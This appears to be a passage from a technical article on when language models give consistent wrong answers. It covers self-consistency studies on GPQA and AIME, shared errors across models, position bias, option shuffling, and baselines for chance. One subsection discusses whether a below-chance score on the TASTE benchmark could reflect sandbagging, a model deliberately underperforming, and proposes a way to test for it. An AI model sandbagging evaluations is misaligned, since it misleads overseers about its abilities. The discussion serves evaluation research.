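These counts show how many wrong answers were consistent, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how many of a model's consistent answers are wrong. Ding measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using data from 53 "runners" on a graduate computer science course.

Each runner compared GPT-4.1 nano against the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with written reasoning against mini without it, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The runners wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, totaling 265,000 samples on 394 questions. Ding gave the same questions to several runners to check errors against other people's prompts.

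The results for GPQA Diamond include two versions of GPT-4.1 mini without written reasoning, because different runners tested it in different comparisons.

| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with agreement of at least 80% | Wrong at that agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
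| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no written reasoning | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and higher if the majority answer tends to be right on questions with more agreement. Over both tests and all conditions, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, with the higher values on AIME. Correctness has only two values, which limits the correlation. If half the answers are right and no two questions have the same agreement, the correlation would be only 0.87 even if every right answer had more agreement than every wrong one.

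When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%). The probability of a uniform guesser reaching this level of agreement in 50 trials is about two in a thousand trillion, so guessing can't explain these answers.

Answers were still more likely to be right when agreement was high. The figures in the table imply that GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly 65% of the questions where agreement was below 80%, compared with 48% where it was at least 80%. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, the error rates were roughly 68% and 36%. The larger model repeated its answers more often but was not right more often, so its agreement was a less useful sign of correctness.

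#### How far the 48% can be trusted

The figure is probably too high for GPT-4.1 when the model is used well. Its majority answers in Ding's data were right only 48% of the time, while Vals AI recorded 65% on the same test. The study tested the full GPT-4.1 only without written reasoning. Asking GPT-4.1 mini for written reasoning reduced its high-agreement error rate from 39% to 28%.

The runners didn't log which version of each model they used, and they may have shared code. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions, with recorded versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82% on average), and both models were right on 48% of the questions. But the difference in rank correlation was small and not statistically significant, so the rerun supports the finding of extra agreement more strongly than the finding of a weaker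 signal. Some questions also have doubtful answer keys, and when Ding shuffled the options, he found that part of the agreement came from the models' tendency to choose certain letters.

The error rate is very different for newer models on easier questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, made in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options. Of 23,170 comparisons, 2,014 had a wrong answer, and 60% of those had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

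Although 60% of the errors were consistent answers, only 5.8% of consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of inconsistent ones. Most errors were consistent because about 90% of all answers were. Consistency was therefore a useful signal here, but discarding the inconsistent answers would have left most of the errors.

The researchers also report that 78% of the consistent errors, or about 940, gave the identical wrong answer on all three altered versions. Wrong answers with a perfect consistency score made up 5.05% of the comparisons, or about 1,170. These counts don't quite match, so the researchers must have defined an identical answer differently for the two measures.

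### The same errors from other testers and other models

An error that one tester sees 50 times could still come from an unlucky prompt. Ding's study can check for this because more than one runner tested the same question. It is possible to call a model "confidently wrong" on a question when agreement was at least 80% and no more than 30% of the samples were right. By this definition, the full GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one runner on 50% of the GPQA questions and for every runner on 28%. On two questions with the correct answer B, every runner got C in all 50 samples, even across different models in the GPT-4.1 family.

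More than half of the questions that caused errors for one runner caused errors for every runner. But on average only about 2.5 runners tested each question under each condition, so "every runner" usually means two or three people. On AIME, wrong answers were often scattered over many numbers, as one would expect with a thousand possible answers instead of four.

Ding then ran a smaller test on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those repeated answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with 20% wrong. Ding could not control these models' temperature or switch off their internal reasoning, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the GPT-4.1 results.

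The Claude models also shared some of GPT-4.1's mistakes. On the 46 questions that both sets of runs covered, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. About 4.7 matches would be expected by chance, after allowing for each model's preference for certain letters. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, compared with 5.3 expected by chance. Opus matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

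#### Thirty-seven models on one test

Evidence of shared errors goes back to at least 2024, when Bradley analysed 37 models' published answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. For every pair of models, Bradley counted how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both had missed. Two models picking independently and uniformly at random among the nine wrong options of a ten-option question would match one time in nine.

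All pairs of models matched more often than chance would predict, by at least 3 standard deviations and a median of 13. These figures are high partly because the samples were large, with a median of about 4,600 shared errors per pair. If all of those questions had ten options, 13 standard deviations would mean matching on about 17% of shared errors instead of 11%. The similarity is real, but most pairs still usually chose different wrong answers. Part of the similarity could come from shared preferences for certain answer letters, since the one-in-nine baseline assumes there are none.

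There were 160 questions that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. On one question all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. When Bradley checked these seven questions, six had either a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

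When nearly all of a large group of models miss a question, there is therefore good reason to check the answer key. One model giving the same answer 37 times is much weaker evidence of a faulty key, because a single misconception can produce every repetition. The 37 models weren't independent either, but they came from several companies and had different training. Even so, the official answer was correct and unique on most of the 160 questions.

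#### Is a second model useful?

In the finance study, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items and found 159 that both models consistently got wrong. That is 3.5 times the roughly 45 they calculated would occur if errors were independent. But 45 is the number expected if each model misses about 10% of the items, which is close to their total error rate. It therefore seems to be the baseline for all 282 shared errors, not just the consistent ones, which would make the ratio about 6. Much of this excess may reflect difficulty, because some questions are hard for both models, so it doesn't by itself show that the models had the same misconception.

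Tan and colleagues found less overlap on open-ended questions. When Qwen2.5 7B made a self-consistent error, another model made an equivalent one 5% to 14% of the time on TriviaQA and 13% to 29% of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. They also detected self-consistent errors better by combining the original probe with one trained on the activations of another model reading the same answer, which raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

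These results are compatible. A matching rate of 14% is far above chance when there are countless possible wrong answers, but the two models still give different answers in the other 86% of errors. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models will often choose the same one. Agreement between models is better evidence than one model's agreement with itself, and it is stronger evidence when the question is open-ended.

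### What changes when a model reasons

Most of the models in these studies answered with little or no reasoning. Comparing them with reasoning models wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds also differ in training and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights.

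Althoubi drew eight samples per question at temperature 0.6 and measured how strongly the wrong answers clustered. If a question has n wrong answers and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the *collision index* is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The index is the probability that two of the wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly twice and wrongly six times. If four of the wrong answers are C and two are D, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It is 1 if all six are C, and 0.2 if they split evenly among the three wrong options. Uniform guessing gives an average of 1/3.

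The table shows the average index on five tests. The first three are mathematics tests with open answers, and the last two are multiple choice.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
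| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, as Althoubi acknowledges, because they involve only two sets of weights from one model family. Six of the ten increases were statistically significant on their own.

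The two modes also made mistakes on different questions. The index requires at least two wrong answers to a question, and a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, so its average comes from harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. One test had too few such questions for the 32B model, but the index rose in the other nine comparisons, by a median of 0.12.

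The index also rose on the open-answer tests, which have no option positions. This is evidence against the idea that a preference for certain positions explains the rise on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi rejects that idea because the weights and the order of the options were the same with reasoning on and off, but this argument is weaker, since reasoning could change how much a model relies on position. With reasoning off, the models still wrote 1,100 to 1,700 tokens per question on average, compared with 5,600 to 7,100 with it on, so the experiment compares shorter and longer working.

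#### Why majority voting loses little

Clustered errors should make majority voting less effective. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins the vote when the five wrong ones split 2–2–1 but loses when all five agree. Yet voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for models both with and without reasoning. Across Althoubi's wider set of eight models, the four with reasoning gained 1.1 percentage points from using eight samples instead of one, while the four without gained 3.5, but the reasoning models had only about a third as many errors to remove.

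Reasoning also made the models right more often, so the spread of wrong answers mattered for fewer questions. When most samples are right, the vote is right regardless of that spread. Althoubi puts a question in the "danger zone" if at most three of its eight samples are right. For the two Qwen3 models, reasoning reduced this group from 37% of questions to 14% on average over the five tests. The reduction was smaller on GPQA Diamond, from 47% to 34% for the 8B model and from 39% to 27% for the 32B model.

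Clustering may still do harm on questions with only one to three right samples. On these questions, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), partly because the reasoning models had few such questions.

#### Repeated readings of one run

A model can also repeat a wrong answer partway through a long stretch of reasoning. Some systems interrupt a model as it reasons to ask for its current answer, and stop the run early if several of these answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on 1,500 runs of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500, asking for an answer every 64 tokens. The first time three consecutive answers agreed, they were right in only 50.5% of cases, while 90.7% of the completed runs ended with the right answer. On one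 problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46.

The interruption itself produced many of these early answers. In a wider set of runs, two wordings of the request gave different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% in the final third. Readings of one run all depend on the same unfinished reasoning, so they are not separate trials. Three matching answers from three complete runs are much better evidence of a stable preference than three matching readings of one run.

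### Scores below chance

A model that makes many consistent errors can score lower on a whole test than random guessing would. If the shortfall is too large to be luck, the model's answers contain information about the answer key. On a test with two options per question, reversing the answers would turn a reliable score of 40% into 60%. With four options, the gain over guessing is smaller. If a model scores 5%, ruling out its choice and guessing among the other three options gives an expected score of 32%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

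A model can score below chance without knowing the subject. For example, a model that always prefers the longer option will score below chance if the longer option is usually wrong. The tester also has to exclude unreadable replies before interpreting the score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred, so guessing gives 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. In August 2026,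 the models they tested scored from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the benchmark in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it.

#### How low is too low for luck?

A score just under 50% means little, since a guesser gets fewer than 46 of 92 pairs right in 46% of attempts. Under the binomial model, a guesser has a 5.9% chance of getting 38 or fewer right and a 3.8% chance of getting 37 or fewer, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a score of 37 or fewer, or about 40%. A tester who had no reason to expect a low score in advance should use a two-sided test, which requires 36 or fewer.

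Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will get a low score by chance. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one gets 37 or fewer right is 11%. For 22 models (the 19 in the August results and the three in November), the chance is 57%.

The binomial model also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. If a language model ranks a proposal low and the researchers favoured it, the model will get most of that proposal's pairs wrong. A model that ranks the proposals in a fixed order unrelated to the researchers' scores has a 50% chance of being right on each pair, but its results on two pairs that share a proposal have a correlation of 1/3 if the researchers preferred that proposal in both pairs or in neither.

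Suppose every proposal appears equally often and is always on the same side. The standard deviation of the total then rises from 4.8 pairs to 8.0, and the threshold for a significantly low score drops from 37 pairs to about 32 (35%). Running the model again on the same pairs would not help, because its preferences would stay the same. The same calculation weakens the evidence that Fable 5 beat chance. Its 60% corresponds to about 55 correct pairs. A guesser would get at least that many right 3.8% of the time, but a model with fixed preferences unrelated to the correct answers would do so about 14% of the time.

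#### Disagreement or deliberate underperformance

If a model stayed well below chance on new proposals, luck would no longer be a good explanation. The model might instead be judging proposals by a standard that conflicts with the researchers'. Baig and colleagues found one such conflict. They had asked the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models gave this a lot of weight even with the same instructions. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. That is only about three pairs, too few to fully explain a drop of nine, from 46 correct to 37.

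Random mistakes in the labels can't explain a score below chance, because they move a good judge's score towards 50% but not past it. For example, if 77% of the labels are right and a model judges 90% of the pairs correctly, independently of the mistakes, it will agree with the labels 72% of the time. For the score to fall below 50%, the model and the researchers would have to disagree systematically. This is possible on TASTE, because its answer key records the researchers' preferences, not the results of the proposed research.

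The model could also be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To score reliably below chance this way, it would have to know which proposals the researchers preferred and choose the others. Random answers would hide the ability better because they would attract less attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the general concerns about GPT-6.2 Astra, but that is weak evidence about its answers on this benchmark.

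A low TASTE score doesn't show that a model is bad at research either. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert on each task to reach the same result. But TasteVal measures progress on a given problem, while TASTE measures agreement about which problems and plans are worthwhile, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

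The first explanations to rule out for the November result are chance and shared proposals, and a score in the high thirties would not rule them out. Testing the model on fresh pairs built from new proposals would show whether the low score persists. If it did, a tester could keep the proposals the same and vary what the model is told about how its judgments will be used. If the low score reflects a sincere difference in taste, it should stay low after that change, whereas deliberate underperformance would probably depend on what the model is told.

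## Experiments that shuffle the options or remove the question

Most of the calculations so far compare a model with a guesser that picks every option equally often. That comparison is fair only if a model without the relevant information spreads its answers evenly. Researchers can check this by hiding the passage a question depends on, removing the question itself or reordering the options, and then counting the model's choices. In these experiments, models rarely pick every option equally often.

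### Nine questions without their passage

In Bradley's experiment from the first section, GPT-4o answered nine three-option reading questions 1,200 times each without seeing the passages. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

Bradley then removed the question too and asked GPT-4o to pick one of the three options. Its answers were still far from evenly spread. On one of those three questions, it still favoured the same wrong option. The options alone were enough to produce that preference, so the wrong answer may have had nothing to do with the question. On another, it favoured a different option without the question, so it had been using the question even though its answer was wrong.

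Position explains little of this, because the model's choices were spread much more evenly across the letters than across the answers' content. Bradley also argues that the test had not leaked into the training data, since a model that had memorised the answers would not prefer wrong ones. That rules out a memorised answer key, but the model could still favour a phrase that was common in its training data.

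Nine questions and one main model are a small basis for a general claim. Even with the passage hidden, a model may know the subject or reject an option that doesn't fit the question, so the trials without the question are a better test of arbitrary preferences.

### Models that cannot randomise on request

Telling a model to guess evenly may not make it do so. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in 2 of 100 independent trials. Raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 had almost no effect. All eight models they tested behaved in nearly the same way, switching from almost always "0" to almost always "1" as the requested probability passed 50%.

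The models often worked out the right probabilities but did not follow them. In one task, a model had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to gene A or gene B, and the best strategy was to choose A 40% of the time. All five tested models worked out that strategy but chose A on almost no trials.

Asking for several random answers at once brought the averages closer to the target but made the answers too regular. With ten answers per reply and a requested rate of 15% "1"s, truly random answers would include three or more "1"s in 18% of replies. Most models instead gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies.

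Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words with a 50% chance of each, but its choices depended on the words and their order. They used 11 pairs, such as "sun" and "moon", and presented each pair in both orders. The model chose the word they had designated in each pair 75.5% of the time when that word came first and 62.6% when it came second. Averaged over the two orders, it picked the designated word 69% of the time and the first-listed word 56% of the time, so content mattered more than position here, as it did in Bradley's experiment.

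Asking a model to choose at random differs from asking it an exam question it can't answer. Still, if models don't randomise when told to, there is little reason to expect them to do so when they are asked for the best answer.

### A model that always answers C

When models guess unevenly on ordinary tests, the clearest pattern is a preference for certain letters. *CARTE*, the French knowledge benchmark, has five options per question, with the correct answers spread almost evenly over the letters. The small model Claire-7B answered 22% of the questions correctly, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It chose D on 56% of all questions and A on 35%, but almost never chose B or C. CroissantLLM, which also scored near chance, chose C on 48%.

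These favourite letters changed with the prompt. When one worked example was added, Claire-7B's most common choice moved from D to C, and CroissantLLM's from C to B. A tester therefore can't measure a model's letter preference once and assume it holds for every prompt.

The extreme case is a model that always answers C. Suppose it takes a 198-question test with four options per question and correct answers spread evenly over the letters. The table shows the expected results after ten trials per question.

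| | Fixed order | New random order on each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25% | 25% |
| Questions right ten times out of ten | about 50 | 0.0002 |
| Questions wrong all ten times | about 148 | 11 |
| Average agreement, counting letters | 100% | 100% |
| Average agreement, counting content | 100% | 42% |

In a fixed order, the model appears to know a quarter of the test and to hold firm misconceptions about the rest. With shuffled options, its answers by content have exactly the same distribution as a uniform guesser's. This holds for any letter preference. If an uninformed model picks position j with probability b_j, a given option appears in that position on a quarter of the trials. The chance of choosing that option is therefore

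(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/4 = 1/4.

Shuffling makes 1/4 the right baseline for a model whose only preference is for positions, but it hides that position bias unless the tester also records which letter the model chose. The tester must also reshuffle the options before each trial, since repeating one shuffled order ten times only tests a different fixed order.

Some testers rotate the options through every position an equal number of times. With 12 trials and four positions, the model that always answers C would choose each option exactly three times. A uniform guesser would produce that tally 2.2% of the time. Rotation balances position, but the binomial and multinomial tests assume random orders, so they would need adjusting.

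*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes two simpler checks for a whole test. The first uses a chi-squared test to compare how often a model chose each letter with an even split. The second uses McNemar's test to compare accuracy in the original order with accuracy in one shuffled order, counting only the questions the model got right in one order and wrong in the other. For a model that does well, the answer key is a better baseline for the letter counts than an even split, because a model that answers everything correctly will reproduce any imbalance in the key.

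### Position bias in larger models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the general-knowledge test MMLU four times, placing the correct answer at A on every question, then at B, C and D. They measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points, all measured at temperature zero.

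| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias falls as models grow, but the trend is weak beyond the smallest model, which had the largest gaps. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B. Asking for step-by-step thinking had a clearer effect, narrowing the gap in six of the eight models and leaving all eight with gaps of about 5 points or less. Only DeepSeek-V3.2's gap grew, from 1.6 to 3.4 points, though it had less position bias in its extended reasoning mode.

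English results don't always carry over to other languages. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages.

A small accuracy gap between answer positions doesn't show that a model guesses evenly, because position affects accuracy only on questions where the model is unsure. A model that knew 96.4% of the answers and always chose A on the rest would have a gap of 3.6 points, the same as GPT-5.2's. Measuring how a strong model guesses requires questions it doesn't know.

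### Shuffling 48 hard questions

Ding tested this on 48 harder questions from GPQA Diamond, with each letter being the correct answer to 12 of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer right, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority answer right, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
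| Same majority content across orders | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answer was "D" | about 16% | about 15% |

The 95% intervals for mini's accuracy are 35% to 65% in the original order and 19% to 41% after shuffling. They overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real drop, especially since both orders used the same questions. A rough test that ignores this pairing and compares 24 correct answers out of 48 with 14 out of 48 gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the evidence for a drop is borderline.

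Luck could explain the drop, as could familiarity with the questions in their original order. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain it, because the original answer key used each letter equally often. Such a preference should have helped on some questions and hurt on others, leaving average accuracy about the same before and after shuffling.

The change in content is stronger evidence that position matters. For nearly two-thirds of the questions, mini's majority answer depended on the order of the options. Its average agreement in Ding's main audit was around 80%, so a model can usually give the same answer when the options are in one order and still change it when they are reordered.

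Both models also chose D less often than the expected 25%. With 48 questions in one order, a rate of 16% could be luck. Over all three orders, it would be about 23 of 144 majority answers, and a uniform guesser would have less than a 1% chance of choosing D that rarely. This calculation treats the orders as independent, which is not quite true.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives independent support. It swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D. The paper notes that this experiment can't show whether the models avoided the letter or the last position. Removing the letters, or printing them out of alphabetical order, would separate the two effects.

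### CoRA: changing the answer choices

Shuffling changes only the order of the four options. Cavalin and colleagues changed which wrong answers appeared beside the correct one. Their score, Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy (*CoRA*), lowers a model's accuracy when it doesn't keep choosing the correct answer across these changes.

Each five-option question in the medical exam MedQA becomes 26 variants, including the original. Ten variants have five options, either the original set or a set in which "none of the above" replaces one wrong answer. Eight have two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer. The other eight have three options, the correct answer, one wrong answer and "none of the above". Half of the variants in each group have their options shuffled. The correct answer is always present, so "none of the above" is always wrong.

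The calculation has three steps. Let A be the model's accuracy on the original questions, and B the share of questions it answers correctly in every variant. The *consistency index* is

CI = 1 − (A − B),

and CoRA is A × CI. A model that loses none of its right answers has B = A, so its index is 1 and its score is unchanged. The table shows the MedQA results, with a last row calculated for a model that guesses uniformly.

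| Model | Original accuracy | Average over variants | Right on all 26 | Consistency index | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Uniform guesser | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

MedLlama3 is the most striking case. In IBM's repetition experiment, which kept the options in a fixed order, it answered about 72% of MedQA questions correctly at least nine times out of ten at temperature 0.3. In this experiment, it answered only 34% of the questions correctly on at least 90% of the variants. The prompts and sampling settings may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that many of its repeated right answers depended on the particular options or their order.

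#### What the guesser's score reveals

The consistency index is misleading because it doesn't correct for chance. It subtracts only the right answers a model loses, and a guesser has few right answers to begin with. A uniform guesser therefore scores 0.80, higher than every model in the table except GPT-4o, although its chance of answering all 26 variants correctly is less than one in ten trillion. A model that got every question wrong would score a perfect 1. BioMistral's 0.73 likewise reflects its low accuracy more than its consistency.

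CoRA multiplies the index by accuracy, which puts the guesser last. But for a fixed B, CoRA falls as A rises above (1 + B)/2, so a model can score higher by getting fewer questions right. With MedLlama3's B of 0.18, that point is an accuracy of 0.59. If the model's original accuracy were 0.60 instead of 0.74 and B stayed the same, its CoRA would rise from 0.32 to 0.35.

A simpler measure is B divided by A, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after every change. That share is 86% for GPT-4o, 42% for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, 29% for BioMistral and 24% for MedLlama3. For a uniform guesser it is practically zero.

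Variants with fewer options also raise the averages, because chance is 20% with five options, 33% with three and 50% with two. A guesser therefore averages 33% over the 26 variants. This explains much of BioMistral's apparent improvement from 0.38 to 0.58. When Cavalin and colleagues used only the ten five-option variants, BioMistral's average was 0.43. Majority scoring is also easier to pass by guessing. By the Poisson-binomial distribution, a guesser gets more than half of the 26 variants right on 2.1% of questions, compared with 0.6% for the ten five-option variants.

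With only five-option variants, the models' CoRA scores rose slightly or stayed the same, and their ranking didn't change. A rise is expected, because CoRA requires a perfect record, and answering all ten variants correctly is easier than answering all 26. This also makes CoRA scores hard to compare between tests with different numbers of options.

### Measuring position bias with empty prompts

A tester can also measure letter or position preferences directly by giving a model meaningless options. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) told each model to choose one of several strings of random letters and repeated this 1,000 times. The shares of choices for each position, p₁ to p_n, estimate the model's position bias when the options have no meaning.

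They then placed the correct answers of a real test mostly in the positions the model disliked, with probabilities proportional to 1/p_i. An uninformed model that picks positions with probabilities p_i would then be right with probability

ℓ = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/p_n),

which is never more than 1/n. If a model picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correct answer appears in them 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. The chance of a lucky right answer is 4/20.8, or 19%.

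This makes luck unequal across models, although Jeong and colleagues present it as a way to make luck equal. On MMLU, they calculate a lucky rate of 20.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude's choices were much more lopsided. If each model knew half of the answers and otherwise followed its position bias, GPT-3.5 Turbo would score about 60% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 50%. Plain random shuffling would give both models a lucky rate of 25% and an expected score of 62.5%.

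They also claim that any accuracy above 1/n under their method must come from understanding. This holds only if the model has the same position preferences on real questions as on random letters, and no preference for the content of wrong or right options. The first assumption is doubtful because, in *CARTE*, one worked example changed the letter a model chose most often.

The experimental results in *SCOPE* should be read with caution. When the researchers removed the letters and shuffled the options, four models that had scored between 63% and 85% on MMLU all fell to about 25%. They interpret the lower scores as the models' true knowledge, but a scoring fault is more likely. Claude 3 Haiku still scored 65% when the options were shuffled but kept their letters, and position bias can't produce that score when the order is random. The paper also prints identical response counts for its two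 tests, for every model and method.

Empty prompts are still useful for measuring position bias when the options can't be shuffled because some, such as "both A and C" or "all of the above", only make sense in a certain order. The rate at which the model picks each position on empty prompts can then replace 1/4 as a rough baseline, provided the real test uses the same prompt format.

### Guessing the most common answers

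Open-ended questions have no options to shuffle, but their answers can still be easy to guess. In mathematics tests, small whole numbers come up far more often than other answers. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that gives the most common answers from the test's training set, in order of frequency, whatever the problem. With k tries, it solves every problem whose answer is among the k most common.

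Yona and colleagues compared this baseline with repeated samples from language models on 128 problems from the competition mathematics set MATH. Every model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the baseline when given many tries. An earlier study had reported that the 160-million-parameter model solved 0.27% of MATH problems on one try but 57% at least once in 10,000 tries. Much of that improvement could have come from producing common answers. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

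Llama-3-70B did much better. With 1,000 tries, it solved 97% of the problems at least once, compared with 73% for the common-answer baseline. Rescaled as in the classical correction for guessing, its gain was (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89%, of what the baseline missed. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 common answers reached 91%, so most of its advantage came from the first ten tries.

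The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, which never repeats an answer. If a test had 100 equally common answers, trying each answer once would solve every problem, while 100 random guesses per problem would solve about 63% of them. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their baseline shows how much a tester can gain by exploiting the test's answers, but it doesn't simulate an uninformed model's guesses.

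### Replacing 1/4 with a measured baseline

These experiments suggest a better baseline for a single multiple-choice question. The model is given the contents of the options without the question, to measure how strongly it favors each option. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the normal trials with a new random order each time. Record the letter and the content chosen, and count unreadable replies separately.
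2. Run at least as many trials without the question, keeping the options, instructions, temperature and reasoning mode the same. Shuffle these trials too.
3. Estimate each option's pull, which is the share of question-free trials on which the model chose it. Add a small constant to every count first, as Jeong and colleagues do, so that no option has an estimated pull of zero.
4. Test whether the counts with the question differ from those without it by more than luck would explain.

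Ding used a similar idea when he compared the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and the Claude models. To estimate how often two models would match by chance, he kept each model's own distribution of wrong answers and shuffled which questions the answers belonged to, rather than assuming the models would match on a third of their shared errors.

The invented tallies below show how much a measured baseline can matter.

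| Option | 100 trials without the question | 20 trials with the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 |
| B (correct) | 55 | 16 |
| C | 15 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 1 |

A uniform guesser would choose B at least 16 times out of 20 about four times in ten million. A guesser that chose B 55% of the time, the rate measured without the question, would do so 1.9% of the time. That rate is an estimate from 100 trials. Fisher's exact test allows for this uncertainty by comparing the two tallies, and gives a p-value of 3.1%. The question probably affects the model's choice, but the evidence is far weaker than the uniform baseline suggests, and the result would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 198 questions. With the same percentages and 100 trials in each condition, the p-value would be about 0.015%, low enough to remain significant after the correction.

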